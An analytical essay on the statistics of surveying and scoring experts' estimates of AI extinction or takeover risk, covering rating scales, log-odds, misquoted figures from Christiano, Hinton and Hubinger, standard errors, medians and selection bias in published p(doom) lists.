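| Roman Yampolskiy, as Axios gives it | 99.99% | 10 | 4.00 |

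Superforecasters and AI experts fall on the same step, so a reader who saw only the steps would conclude that they agree, even though one group's estimate is about eight times the other's. The same reader would think that people who say 9% disagree with people who say 11%, because those estimates fall on different steps, though hardly anyone would act differently on them.

*What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* also gives similar views different labels, which its editors chose. It labels Paul Christiano's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people "Little chance". It labels Lina Khan's "Maybe, like, 15%", the midpoint of Christiano's range, "Unlikely", which is one step higher on that page.

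Log-odds spread out the estimates near 0% and 100%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. The log-odds are the logarithm of this number:

log-odds = log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and each increase of one in log-odds multiplies the odds by ten. The superforecasters and the AI experts are now 0.91 apart, about nine times the distance between 9% and 11%. The two versions of Yampolskiy's estimate, which shared the top step, are two units apart.

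The distance between two estimates in log-odds shows how much evidence it would take to bring one person round to the other's view. Suppose new evidence appears that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, everyone should multiply their odds by ten. This raises 0.38% to 3.7% and 50% to 91%. The second change looks much larger in percentages, but both people have moved by one unit of log-odds.

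But log-odds don't fix the distortion caused by rounding. On a scale with one step for each whole unit, there is a boundary at −1, or about 9.1%. The superforecasters no longer share a step with the AI experts, but 9% and 11% are still on different steps. Any scale with steps will separate some estimates that are nearly equal.

Log-odds can also magnify the least reliable part of people's answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format and added example odds, college graduates' median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. That drop is only two percentage points, but it is 5.8 units of log-odds, about three times the distance between the superforecasters and the AI safety leaders. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds. Replacing a 0% answer with 0.1% puts that person at −3, while replacing it with 0.0001% puts them at −6.

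Percentages are better than log-odds for showing how much risk people think there is. A rise from 40% to 50% adds ten percentage points of risk but only 0.18 units of log-odds. A rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 adds about 0.01 percentage points but two units of log-odds. For a government deciding how much to spend on safety, the first change would usually matter far more.

### What happens when labels become numbers

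Averaging labels such as "unlikely" and "likely" requires numbering them, which treats them as equally far apart even though they often aren't. For a question about whether AI systems in 2028 will be able to explain their decisions truthfully, ESPAI defined "very unlikely" as below 10%, "unlikely" as 10% to 40%, "even odds" as 40% to 60%, "likely" as 60% to 90% and "very likely" as above 90%. These ranges are 10, 30, 20, 30 and 10 percentage points wide.

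If we number the labels from 1 to 5, the averages can rank two groups the wrong way round. Suppose the two members of one group put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and 55%. They answer "very unlikely" (1) and "even odds" (3), for an average score of 2. The two members of a second group put the chance at 12% and 42%, so they answer "unlikely" (2) and "even odds" (3), for an average of 2.5. The second group seems more worried, but its average probability is 27%, compared with 30% for the first.

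Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, explain when errors like this occur. They warn that analyses treating ordered labels as measured quantities cannot reliably detect these errors, and recommend statistical models designed for ordered answers. Averages of labels are often good enough for a rough comparison, especially when two groups are far apart, but small differences between averages are not very reliable.

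An average makes even less sense when the labels don't measure one thing. Edmondson's *Spectrum of AI Views* arranges opinion in six positions: sceptical, cautious, adaptive, optimistic, exponential and apocalyptic. Expectations of AI's power roughly rise from first to last, but the outlook improves only until "exponential", where people expect great prosperity, and then drops sharply at "apocalyptic". "Cautious" is mostly a view about regulation, which many people in the apocalyptic group share. If we number the positions from 1 to 6, the average of a sceptic and someone in the apocalyptic group is 3.5, halfway between "adaptive" and "optimistic".

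### Policy views, values and temperament

Someone's outlook is a poor guide to the policies they support. In ESPAI's 2023 round, 70% of those asked wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Since 68% of all respondents were net optimists and the safety question went to a random subset, at least about 38% of those asked must have been net optimists who wanted more safety research. Only 39% said that faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, so many net optimists did not choose faster progress.

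*ai compass tests* describes an online quiz, the AI Safety Compass, with an axis that runs from scepticism about AI risks to prioritising safety research. A person who thinks the risk of extinction is only 1%, but that even this justifies a huge research effort, belongs at both ends. Another quiz, the AI Future Compass, separates the danger of AI from whether human institutions will handle it safely. That is a better division, though how well institutions handle AI still affects how dangerous it is.

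Scoring support for regulation as pessimism would also separate people with similar forecasts. *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* gives LeCun and Sam Altman the same label for extinction. The editors rate LeCun "Very unlikely" on whether there should be international regulation of advanced AI. They rate Altman "Probably" because he has suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Combining the two ratings would make Altman look much more afraid of extinction than LeCun, with no evidence that he is.

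The same page treats some value judgements as probability estimates. Yoshua Bengio's "Unlikely" rating on extinction is based on a passage in which he calls even "the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe" unacceptable. Someone could hold that view whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or one in two. The editors rate Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, "Very unlikely" because he called talk of existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" from problems such as privacy and bias. His remark strongly suggests a low estimate, but it is mainly about what deserves attention.

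Temperament is also easy to mistake for a forecast. Before giving her estimate of 15%, Khan said "I have to stay an optimist on this one" and that she was leaning towards lower risk. Her estimate was still three times ESPAI's median and higher than Geoffrey Hinton's 10%. A rater would place her among the optimists based on her description of herself, but among the more worried based on her number. The abstract of *P(doom) versus AI optimism* conflates attitude and forecast by using p(doom) to mean both extremely negative attitudes to AI and the probability that AI takes over the world.

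People may also disagree about who has to benefit for an outcome to count as good. If two people both expect AI to replace humanity, one could answer "extremely good" because they welcome AI as a worthy successor, while the other answers "extremely bad".

*An AI Opinions Chart* gives a milder example from physics. Two physicists may agree that AI will take over routine calculations but never do truly creative work, and both could say that AI will be good for physics. One thinks most physicists do worthwhile research and hopes AI will give them more time for creative ideas. The other thinks most physicists produce only routine work and looks forward to AI driving them out so that the few original thinkers can take over.

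## How does one public statement become a score, and how far can it move it?

To assign someone a score, a rater picks one of their public statements, decides what it implies, chooses a point on a scale and publishes the result, often without the statement's original deadline or condition. A different choice at any stage can change the score even if the speaker's views stay the same.

The AI opinions website *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* deserves credit for letting visitors check its labels. Under each one it prints the quotation, its date and where it appeared. It also tags every rating. Of the 22 ratings for extinction, four are tagged "Clearly Stated", four "Related Statement" and 14 "Editors Estimate", so a careful visitor can see that most of the labels are guesses.

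### From quotation to label

The choice of quotation alone can determine the label. The editors gave Sam Altman the label "Very unlikely" based on his signature on the 2023 declaration about extinction. If they had used his 2015 remark that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", they could hardly have chosen a label below "Likely".

The signature reveals little about a signatory's estimate, because people with very different estimates signed. If Anyone Builds It lists two signatories who gave high estimates in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said 70%, and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said more than 80%. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also got "Very unlikely", for a speech in which she warned of "very real threats" and read the declaration aloud.

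The editors then had to decide what each quotation implied about extinction, and their labels lost some of the original meaning. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in April 2024 that nothing the field was working on "in the next year" came close to an existential risk, but his label, "Very unlikely", leaves out the one-year limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky's label, "Almost certain", comes from a sentence about what happens if people try to build AGI, and it leaves out that condition.

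Users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 47% chance that the transition to AI far smarter than humans would be positive. The editors rated this "Probably not" for extinction. But extinction is only one of the outcomes that share the remaining 53%, so the forecasters' probability of extinction could have been anywhere from zero to 53%.

Even the four "Clearly Stated" ratings aren't plain estimates of extinction. Paul Christiano was talking about an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and Dario Amodei was talking about something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Lina Khan's quotation gives a number but no outcome. The ESPAI entry combines two questions. The 1,321 researchers it mentions estimated extinction or disempowerment, while the words "extremely bad" come from the question about AI's overall impact. The entry's number is correct only because the median answer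 to both questions was 5%.

The editors labeled Khan's 15% and Amodei's 10% to 25% "Unlikely", one step higher than Christiano's 10% to 20%. No simple rule produces this order. Going by the bottom of each range would give Christiano and Amodei the same label, since both start at 10%. Going by the middle would give Christiano the same label as Khan, and going by the top would rank Christiano above Khan.

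Wide ranges are even harder to score. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said the risk was "Bigger than 5% and lower than 95%", and the editors scored this as "About even", presumably because 50% is in the middle. But someone who thinks the risk is 10% or 90% could say the same thing. "About even" suggests that Bostrom chose a point in the range, when he only ruled out the two ends.

A label can also remain after the person's view has changed. The newest quotation under the extinction question dates from May 2024, and Christiano's is from April 2023. Visitors can check the dates, but anyone who copies only the labels into a chart will present old views as current. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* has a similar problem, because its percentages are easy to copy without the note beside them. Each percentage links to its source, and PauseAI warns in the note that definitions vary and that people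 often give no time horizon.

### Yes, no or maybe

IEEE Spectrum's *The AI Apocalypse*, a scorecard from 2023, used an even coarser scale. Its editors searched news articles, social media and books for statements by 22 prominent people in AI, then used their "best judgment" to assign each person a yes, no or maybe on whether large language models would lead to AGI and whether AGI would bring disaster. They invited anyone they had misjudged to write in and promised to fix mistakes. This is a sensible safeguard, but it only corrects errors that the people scored notice and report.

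According to The Decoder's *22 AI experts and their opinions on LLM to AGI*, eight of the 22 thought language models could lead to AGI and four thought AGI could lead to doomsday. Read literally, "could" includes anyone who puts the risk at 1%, so the total depends heavily on where the editors drew the line between "maybe" and "yes". Moving one person from "maybe" to "yes" would raise the doomsday share from 18% to 23%. The three-answer scale also wouldn't show a rise in someone's estimate from 15% to 40% if both count as "maybe".

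Language models can read far more than a small team of editors. Brooks and Dupuis had one look for people's rough p(doom), using a web search and up to 1,000 tweets per account. That should reduce the influence of any single remark. But they report no test of the results against what the people themselves would answer, and a model that searches the web may just repeat somebody else's list.

More text also doesn't help if the model repeats the same mistake, such as taking sarcasm literally. In a companion analysis of posts on two other social networks, Bluesky and Truth Social, Dupuis found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes cited a joking or sarcastic post in support of a claim when the post meant the opposite. People can also make mistakes when writing up the results. The text described 64% of Bluesky claims as "very negative" about AI, but a reader pointed out that the chart above it appeared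 to show 64% as only "somewhat negative". Dupuis welcomed the correction and described the work as exploratory and "fairly low-effort".

Two figures reported for Kokotajlo's P(doom) differ by about 50 percentage points. The forum post *P(doom) ranges from 10 to 99 depending on who you ask*, which summarises what a search tool found in podcast episodes, puts both Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander at around 20%. In 2023 Kokotajlo said 70% and called estimates below about 20% "very unreasonable". He may have changed his mind, or the tool may have given one person's number to both.

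### How Hubinger's number became Coxon's

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. This is a claim about what other people believe, and "could" fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 50%. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and, as quoted by IBTimes Australia, put the risk at ">10% within the next decade", which means by 2036.

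News coverage soon blurred the two statements. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, quotes Coxon accurately, but the headline presents the claim as Coxon's own belief. This matters little, since Coxon plainly shares the fear. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article makes a more important change by moving Hubinger's deadline to "this decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 1% a year, and about 4.4% by the end of 2030. The new deadline puts the full 10% in that shorter period, which more than doubles the risk for those years.

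A later article in the Canadian newspaper L'Express reported that Coxon was convinced there was a 10% probability of AI killing all humans within ten years. The passages of his post quoted by Forlini, the Los Angeles Times and IBTimes Australia contain no percentage. Both the number and the ten-year period are Hubinger's, so L'Express most likely confused the two men. A rater relying on this article would give Coxon a precise score based on Hubinger's estimate.

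The words "greater than" also disappeared. Hubinger's ">10%" is a minimum that someone who believed 40% could have written, so a list that records it as 10% uses the lowest number he could have meant. If the same list also gives 10% for Coxon and for Geoffrey Hinton, who was commenting on a figure already in the news, three experts will seem to have independently agreed on 10%.

### What Christiano has said since 2023

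Christiano's score depends heavily on which of his 2023 statements a rater picks. His 10% to 20% comes from a podcast that April. Al-Sibai reported it under the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, which gives only the top of the range. Christiano also published more detailed estimates that year, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lays out. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 11% to most humans dying because of a takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and 46% to humanity somehow ruining its future for good within those ten years. A list could give his p(doom) as low as 11% or as high as 46% and still cite him correctly.

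Christiano gave new estimates when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, which he estimated in a footnote at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Chivers quoted the phrase and Axios quoted Christiano's warning that most people could die, but neither report included the numbers.

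Two months later he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the transcript in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he then declined to give a single number, because any number would only express someone's opinion. He said the risk would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as fast as they could. He hoped it would be much lower, because they won't go that fast, but he thought it would remain "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. The podcast host Rob Wiblin mentions the condition in his introduction to the transcript, but then urges people to help drive the risk "down from 50%", as if 50% were Christiano's actual estimate.

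| Date | Christiano's estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 10% to 20% | AI takeover, with many or most humans dead | None stated |
| September 2026 | 4% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year |
| September 2026 | 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Three years |
| November 2026 | "High risk" | AI takeover | Three years |
| November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | If developers go as fast as they can |
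| November 2026 | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | One year |

The middle of Christiano's 2023 range and his three-year estimate from September 2026 were both 15%, but they aren't directly comparable because the 2023 estimate had no deadline. Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* reports that Christiano's 2023 timelines for powerful AI were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Multiplying the 15% for 2030 by his 22% for a takeover gives about a 3% chance of a takeover by 2030, if we assume that powerful AI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived. By September 2026, he gave 15% to something similar by late 2029. On this crude calculation, his estimate of the near-term risk had risen about fivefold.

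Most of that change seems to concern when AI will become powerful rather than how dangerous it will be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano describes much the same world as he might have in 2016. An outlook scale would record the change mainly as growing pessimism.

The change between September and November 2026 is much less clear. A 15% chance of losing control of the world is a high risk by any normal standard, even though "high risk" sounds far more alarming than 15%. Under ESPAI's definitions, an event with a 15% chance would be "unlikely". The two labels are compatible because "high risk" also depends on how bad the outcome would be.

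*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Christiano's podcast comment in full, but its headline makes his one-year estimate look two and a half times as high as September's 4%. Whether 4% is "more like" 10% or 1% depends on whether you compare them by subtraction or by ratio. The midpoint in percentage points is 5.5%, so 4% is closer to 1%. By ratio, however, the midpoint is √(1% × 10%), or about 3.2%, which puts 4% closer to 10%. People who work with small probabilities often think in ratios, so Christiano could have said the risk was "more like" 10% than 1% without having changed his estimate.

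He had probably changed his risk estimate somewhat. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in two months he had raised the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two-thirds, partly because of a surge in AI mathematics in October. If all the risk depended on that acceleration and nothing else had changed, his three-year estimate would rise from 15% to 20%, a much smaller increase than the headlines suggest.

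### Hinton's 10% to 20%, and then 10%

A list of Hinton's figures without their deadlines would show him becoming more optimistic, even though his estimate of the risk per year has risen. In December 2024, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within the next three decades, according to the Romanian news report *Geoffrey Hinton avertizează*, whose headline used only the 20%. In September 2026, he said that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate.

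To compare the two estimates, suppose again that the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving ten years is then the cube root of the chance of surviving thirty. A 10% risk over thirty years becomes 1 − 0.9^(1/3), or about 3.5%, over ten years, and a 20% risk becomes about 7.2%. The 2026 figure of 10% over ten years is higher than both. Hinton thought in 2024 that AI smarter than humans was probably still years away, so he may have expected most of the danger to come late in the thirty years. In that case, his earlier ten-year estimate would have been even lower, and the increase larger.

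Hinton would probably object to this arithmetic. IBTimes Australia quotes him as telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The comparison shows that his numbers don't support the claim that he has grown more optimistic, but it can't measure how worried he has become.

### How far one remark moves an average

Suppose a rater scores each of a person's public statements from 1 (no worry about AI) to 10 (certain of disaster) and averages them. With n earlier statements, a new one changes the average as follows:

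new average = old average + (new score − old average) / (n + 1).

If the person has made five statements scored 3 and then makes one scored 9, their average rises from 3 to 3 + 6/6 = 4. If they had made only one earlier statement, also scored 3, it rises from 3 to 3 + 6/2 = 6. A rater who uses only the latest statement would give 9 in both cases.

| Earlier statements | Average before | Average after a 9 | Latest statement only |
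|---|---|---|---|
| Five scored 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| One scored 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| None | No score | 9 | 9 |

The same remark can move a person's score by one point or by six, depending on the rater's rule and how much the person has already said. Scores change most easily for people who rarely speak about AI, and some people get many more chances to be quoted than others. The AI opinions website displays one quotation per person for each question, so replacing that quotation can change the whole rating.

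### Allowing for unreliable statements

The average and the latest-statement rule both treat each score as exact. But people choose their words a little differently each time. At his first Toronto lecture, Christiano warned of material risk within six to 12 months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he said "six to 18 months" the next day, though he probably hadn't changed his mind.

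Political scientists have the same problem when they use election manifestos to place parties on a left-right scale. In one common method, trained coders divide a manifesto into short statements and sort them into categories, and researchers subtract the share of left-wing statements from the share of right-wing ones. In *Treating Words as Data with Error* (2009), Kenneth Benoit, Michael Laver and Slava Mikhaylov pointed out that a party with the same policies could easily have written a slightly different manifesto. They estimated how much its score could vary as a result by repeatedly drawing random samples of the manifesto's statements and recalculating the score. Many of the apparent shifts in party policy between elections were too small to distinguish from chance.

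Scores based on short texts are much less reliable, as a simplified case shows. Suppose 60% of a party's statements are right-wing and 40% are left-wing, which gives a score of +20 on a scale from −100 to +100. A score based on 100 statements would typically be off by about 10 points. A score based on one statement could only be −100 or +100, so even a moderate party would look extreme. A single quotation about AI is also just one statement, though it can be more informative than the one in this example if it contains a number.

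A rater can allow for this by starting from a prior, a guess about the person made before reading any of their statements, and giving new statements only part of the weight. If errors in the prior and in the statements follow bell curves, the best estimate is

score = prior + w × (average statement − prior), where w = P² / (P² + N²/n).

P is the standard deviation of the prior, or how far the guess is typically off. N is the standard deviation of the error in a single statement, from the speaker's loose wording and the rater's misreadings. n is the number of statements.

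Suppose the prior is 5, with a standard deviation of 2, and each statement has a standard deviation of 3. For one statement scored 9, the weight w is 4 / (4 + 9), or about 0.31, and the score rises from 5 to 6.2. For four statements scored 9, w is 4 / (4 + 2.25) = 0.64, and the score rises to 7.6. The score's standard deviation falls from 2 to about 1.7 after one statement and 1.2 after four.

This works only if the four statements are independent. Four newspapers quoting one lecture count as one statement, and the score should stay at 6.2. Four interviews in the week after an alarming event provide more evidence than one interview, but less than four spread over a year. The standard deviations in this example are guesses. A rater could estimate part of N by having several people score the same quotations separately, and another part by comparing remarks the same person made a few days apart.

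### When a large move is right

This formula assumes that a person's view stays the same, so it reacts too slowly when someone changes their mind. In 2023 Hendrycks said that his p(doom) was above 80% and that it had been about 20% two years earlier. Averaging the two gives roughly 50%, which matches neither estimate. The latest-statement rule is right in this case because he reported the change himself.

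Most people don't announce a change so clearly, so the rater has to judge whether a surprising remark reflects a new view or just unusual wording. That judgment depends mainly on how reliable the remarks are. Suppose the person with five statements scored 3 makes a new one scored 9, and the prior is still 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Before seeing the new statement, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the person has changed their mind, and that any new view would follow the same prior.

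If each statement has a standard deviation of 3, a 9 is only about twice as likely from someone who has changed their mind as from someone who hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a change rises from 10% to 18%, so the rater should mostly keep the old score. If the standard deviation is 1, a 9 is very unlikely from someone whose view is still near 3, and the chance of a change rises above 99.9%. The rater should then set aside the old statements and combine the new one with the prior, which gives a score of 8.2.

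Numbers with a stated outcome and deadline are closer to the second case, and adjectives are closer to the first. Christiano's figures from 2023 and September 2026 justify a large move on any scale that measures risk over the next few years. His switch from "meaningful risk" to "high risk" two months later justifies a much smaller move. The best evidence for that smaller move is what he said about accelerating progress, rather than the stronger adjective.

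## How much noise is there in the average of a small group?

Averaging several people's answers cancels out some of the noise in each one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the median of the XPT participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. But an average still depends on who happened to be in the group. If the organisers had picked different people of the same kind, the average would have been slightly different, and the standard error measures how different it would typically be. For the mean of a random sample,

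standard error = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the individual answers and n is the number of people. Because of the square root, it takes four times as many people to halve the standard error. About 95% of the time, the sample's mean is within two standard errors of the mean for the whole population.

In Kauk's reanalysis, the 1,321 answers to ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The table shows what this spread implies for groups of different sizes.

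| Group | People | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, general extinction question, 2023 | 1,321 | 0.6 points |
| ESPAI, same question, 2022 | 149 | 1.9 points |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 | 3.0 points |
| Made-up panel | 10 | 7.3 points |

The spread in 2022 was almost the same, at 22 points. ESPAI's spread is only an illustration for the safety leaders and the panel of ten, and the safety leaders' actual spread may well be larger.

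If ten randomly chosen researchers had a mean of 16%, the mean for all researchers could be from about 2% to 31%. That range is rough, because the two-standard-error rule works badly for small groups with lopsided answers. Most panels of ten would include nobody nearly certain of doom, so their means would be somewhat too low, while an occasional panel's mean would be far too high.

Sample size also affects how seriously to take a strange result. In 2022, ESPAI's loss-of-control question had a mean of 20.5%, compared with 15.7% for the general question, although it describes a narrower event. The medians were in the same illogical order, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) named noise as a possible reason, since different random groups had answered the two questions. This was sensible at the time, because the standard error of the difference between the means (the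 square root of the sum of their squared standard errors) was about 2.7 points, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as 4.8 points about one time in twelve. In 2023 the gap was smaller, at 3.2 points, but the groups were so much larger that chance became an unlikely explanation.

A small standard error doesn't mean people agree. The uncertainty band around ESPAI's combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* attributes this to the larger sample and warns that respondents' predictions had not converged.

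### One answer of 99%

If ten people answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%, their mean is 10.4% and their median is 5%. If someone who answers 99% replaces one of the people who answered 5%, the mean nearly doubles, rising by 94/10 = 9.4 points to 19.8%. The same replacement would raise the mean by 1.6 points in a group of 59 and by 0.07 points in a group of 1,321.

The median of the ten rises from 5% to 7.5%, because the two middle answers are now 5% and 10%. It would have risen by the same amount if the new person had answered 10%, since the median depends on which side of the middle an answer falls, not how far away it is. Among ESPAI's 1,321 respondents, the replacement wouldn't move the median, because so many people near the middle answered exactly 5%.

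The median is less stable when a group is split into two camps. If five people answer 1% and six answer 50%, the median is 50%. If one person then moves from 50% to 1%, the median drops to 1%, while the mean falls only from 27.7% to 23.3%. An organiser who invites equal numbers of sceptics and alarmed researchers could easily end up with such a group.

### Which XPT groups really differed?

The standard error of a median has no equally simple formula, so researchers often use bootstrapping. They draw a new group of the same size at random from the actual answers, allowing the same answer to come up more than once, and take its median. After repeating this thousands of times, they report the range that contains the middle 95% of the medians. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these ranges for the XPT's estimates of human extinction caused by AI by 2100.

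| Group | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

The superforecasters' interval lies entirely below those of the nuclear and biological risk experts and the general existential risk experts, which is good evidence that they gave lower estimates than either group. Their interval overlaps slightly with the AI experts' interval, between 0.49% and 0.75%. The AI experts probably still gave higher estimates, because both medians would have to be off in opposite directions for the true values to meet. The size of the gap is very uncertain. The ratio of the two medians is about eight, but combining the intervals on a logarithmic scale gives a rough range for the true ratio of just above 1 to almost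 50.

The results don't support any firm ranking of the three expert groups. The AI experts' interval contains the nuclear and biological risk experts' entire interval, so their respective medians of 3% and 2% don't show that the AI experts worry more about AI. The general existential risk experts' interval overlaps with that of the nuclear and biological risk experts only from 1.9% to 4.03%, but their higher median could still be noise. The AI experts' interval is especially wide because there were only about 30 of them and their answers varied greatly. It also includes the ESPAI median of 5%, so the difference between the XPT's AI experts and ESPAI's researchers could be noise, even without considering that the two surveys asked different questions.

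The interval of 0.10% to 0.75% describes where the median would probably fall if the institute had recruited other superforecasters like these 88. It doesn't mean that superforecasters are 95% sure the risk is in that range. Recruiting a thousand more would narrow the interval even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

### Why did ESPAI's mean fall from 14% to 9%?

Even two large samples can give misleading evidence of a trend. On ESPAI's outlook question, the mean probability of "extremely bad" results fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of people who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. The means alone would lead a reader to think researchers had become about a third less worried in a year, while the medians alone would show no change.

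Sampling noise can't plausibly explain the fall. The question had 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. Even with a standard deviation of 23 points, which is probably too high for this question, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.1 points. The fall was more than four times that.

Researchers don't seem to have become less worried about extinction either. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer went from 15.7% to 16.2% on the general extinction question and from 20.5% to 19.4% on the loss-of-control question. If overall worry had dropped by five points, at least one of these means should have fallen noticeably.

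The 2022 result looks like an outlier, because the mean was also 9% in 2016. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) shows that the share of people who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50% chance rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. A change like this affects the mean far more than the median. Suppose 6% of respondents answer 70% instead of 10%. The mean rises by 3.6 points, but the median doesn't change because 10% was already above it.

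The choice of venues is one of several changes between 2022 and 2023 that could have brought the mean back down. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 survey added four others. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, participants who had published at the original two venues, 58% of the total, had very similar opinions to the full sample. Its detailed comparison covers only when AI will reach various milestones, so researchers from the new venues could still have been less worried. But if the 58% had kept a mean of 14%, everyone else would have needed a mean of about 2% to bring the total down to 9%, which is hard to believe given how similar their other opinions were.

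Less worried people may also have quit the 2022 survey partway through. Only 73% of respondents finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, and 179 of the 738 people who started it never answered the outlook question. Dropouts can't explain the whole fall, though, because the 2022 mean would have been 10.6% even if all 179 had answered 0%. Payment is also a weak explanation, since AI Impacts usually offered money in 2022 too.

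AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023. The topic respondents have just thought about may affect how they divide the 100%. This could have changed answers to the outlook question without changing answers to the extinction questions. That would fit the results, but only an experiment that varied the order could confirm it. The fall may also have several small causes. In any case, it is poor evidence that researchers became less afraid of AI.

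### Mean, median or something else?

Forecasters sometimes use a third kind of average, the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root, where n is the number of people, and convert the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the log-odds, so changing one person's answer from 1% to 0.01% can lower the result a lot, while it barely changes an ordinary mean.

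With this method, a single answer of 0% makes the whole product zero, so analysts have to replace zeros with a small number or leave them out. The table shows the effect on the original ten answers: 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

| Treatment of the 0% answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds, as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 10.4% | 5% | 0% |
| Replace it with 0.0001% | 10.4% | 5% | 2.1% |
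| Replace it with 0.1% | 10.4% | 5% | 4.0% |
| Leave it out | 11.6% | 5% | 6.0% |

The person who answered 0% probably meant a very small probability and rounded it down. The analyst has to guess which number to use instead, and the choice between two tiny numbers nearly doubles the group's result. The problem can be much worse in real surveys. AI Impacts reports that 25% of respondents in 2022 gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 0%. Replacing those answers with 0.1% instead of 0.0001% would multiply the group's odds by 5.6.

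The choice of average also matters when no forecast is zero. Seven of the 163 XPT forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 were exactly 0%. When those are excluded and the rest are converted to a risk per year, the mean is 0.12%, the median 0.013% and the geometric mean of odds 0.005%. The mean is about 22 times the geometric mean of odds.

The best average depends on its purpose. The mean suits someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right and wants to know how much risk to plan for, but a few very high answers can dominate it. The median better describes a typical respondent. The geometric mean of odds makes sense when forecasters have good reasons for choosing one in 10,000 over one in 100. Most people probably lack such reasons, given how far the public's estimates fell when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds and showed examples. For a small group, printing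 every answer is often more informative than any average, and ten numbers fit on one line.

### Why a list of famous people is different

Dividing the standard deviation of ten published p(doom) figures by √10 does not give a valid standard error for their mean. The formula assumes a random sample, in which everyone in the population had the same chance of being chosen, but the published figures come from people who are well known and willing to give a number.

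Suppose 80% of AI researchers would put the risk at 5% and the other 20% would put it at 60%, so the true mean is 16%. Suppose also that researchers in the second group are four times as likely to end up on a public list. Half the list will then come from that group, and the list's mean will be around 32.5%, about twice the true mean.

The standard error is 5.5 points with 25 names and 1.4 points with 400, but the mean is still around 32.5%. Adding more names selected in the same way makes the wrong answer look more precise. Selection could also shift the mean in the other direction, if cautious employers discouraged their most worried staff from speaking, and the standard error would not show that either.

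People on these lists also influence one another, as when Geoffrey Hinton endorsed Evan Hubinger's 10%. Copied figures make the answers more alike, which lowers the standard deviation and therefore the standard error, even though the list contains less information than the same number of independent answers would.

Surveys can have a milder form of the same fault. ESPAI's mean has a standard error of 0.6 points, but 85% of the people it invited in 2023 didn't respond. If the nonrespondents' answers would have averaged four points lower than the respondents', the mean for everyone invited would be 3.4 points lower than the reported mean, a difference of more than five times the standard error.

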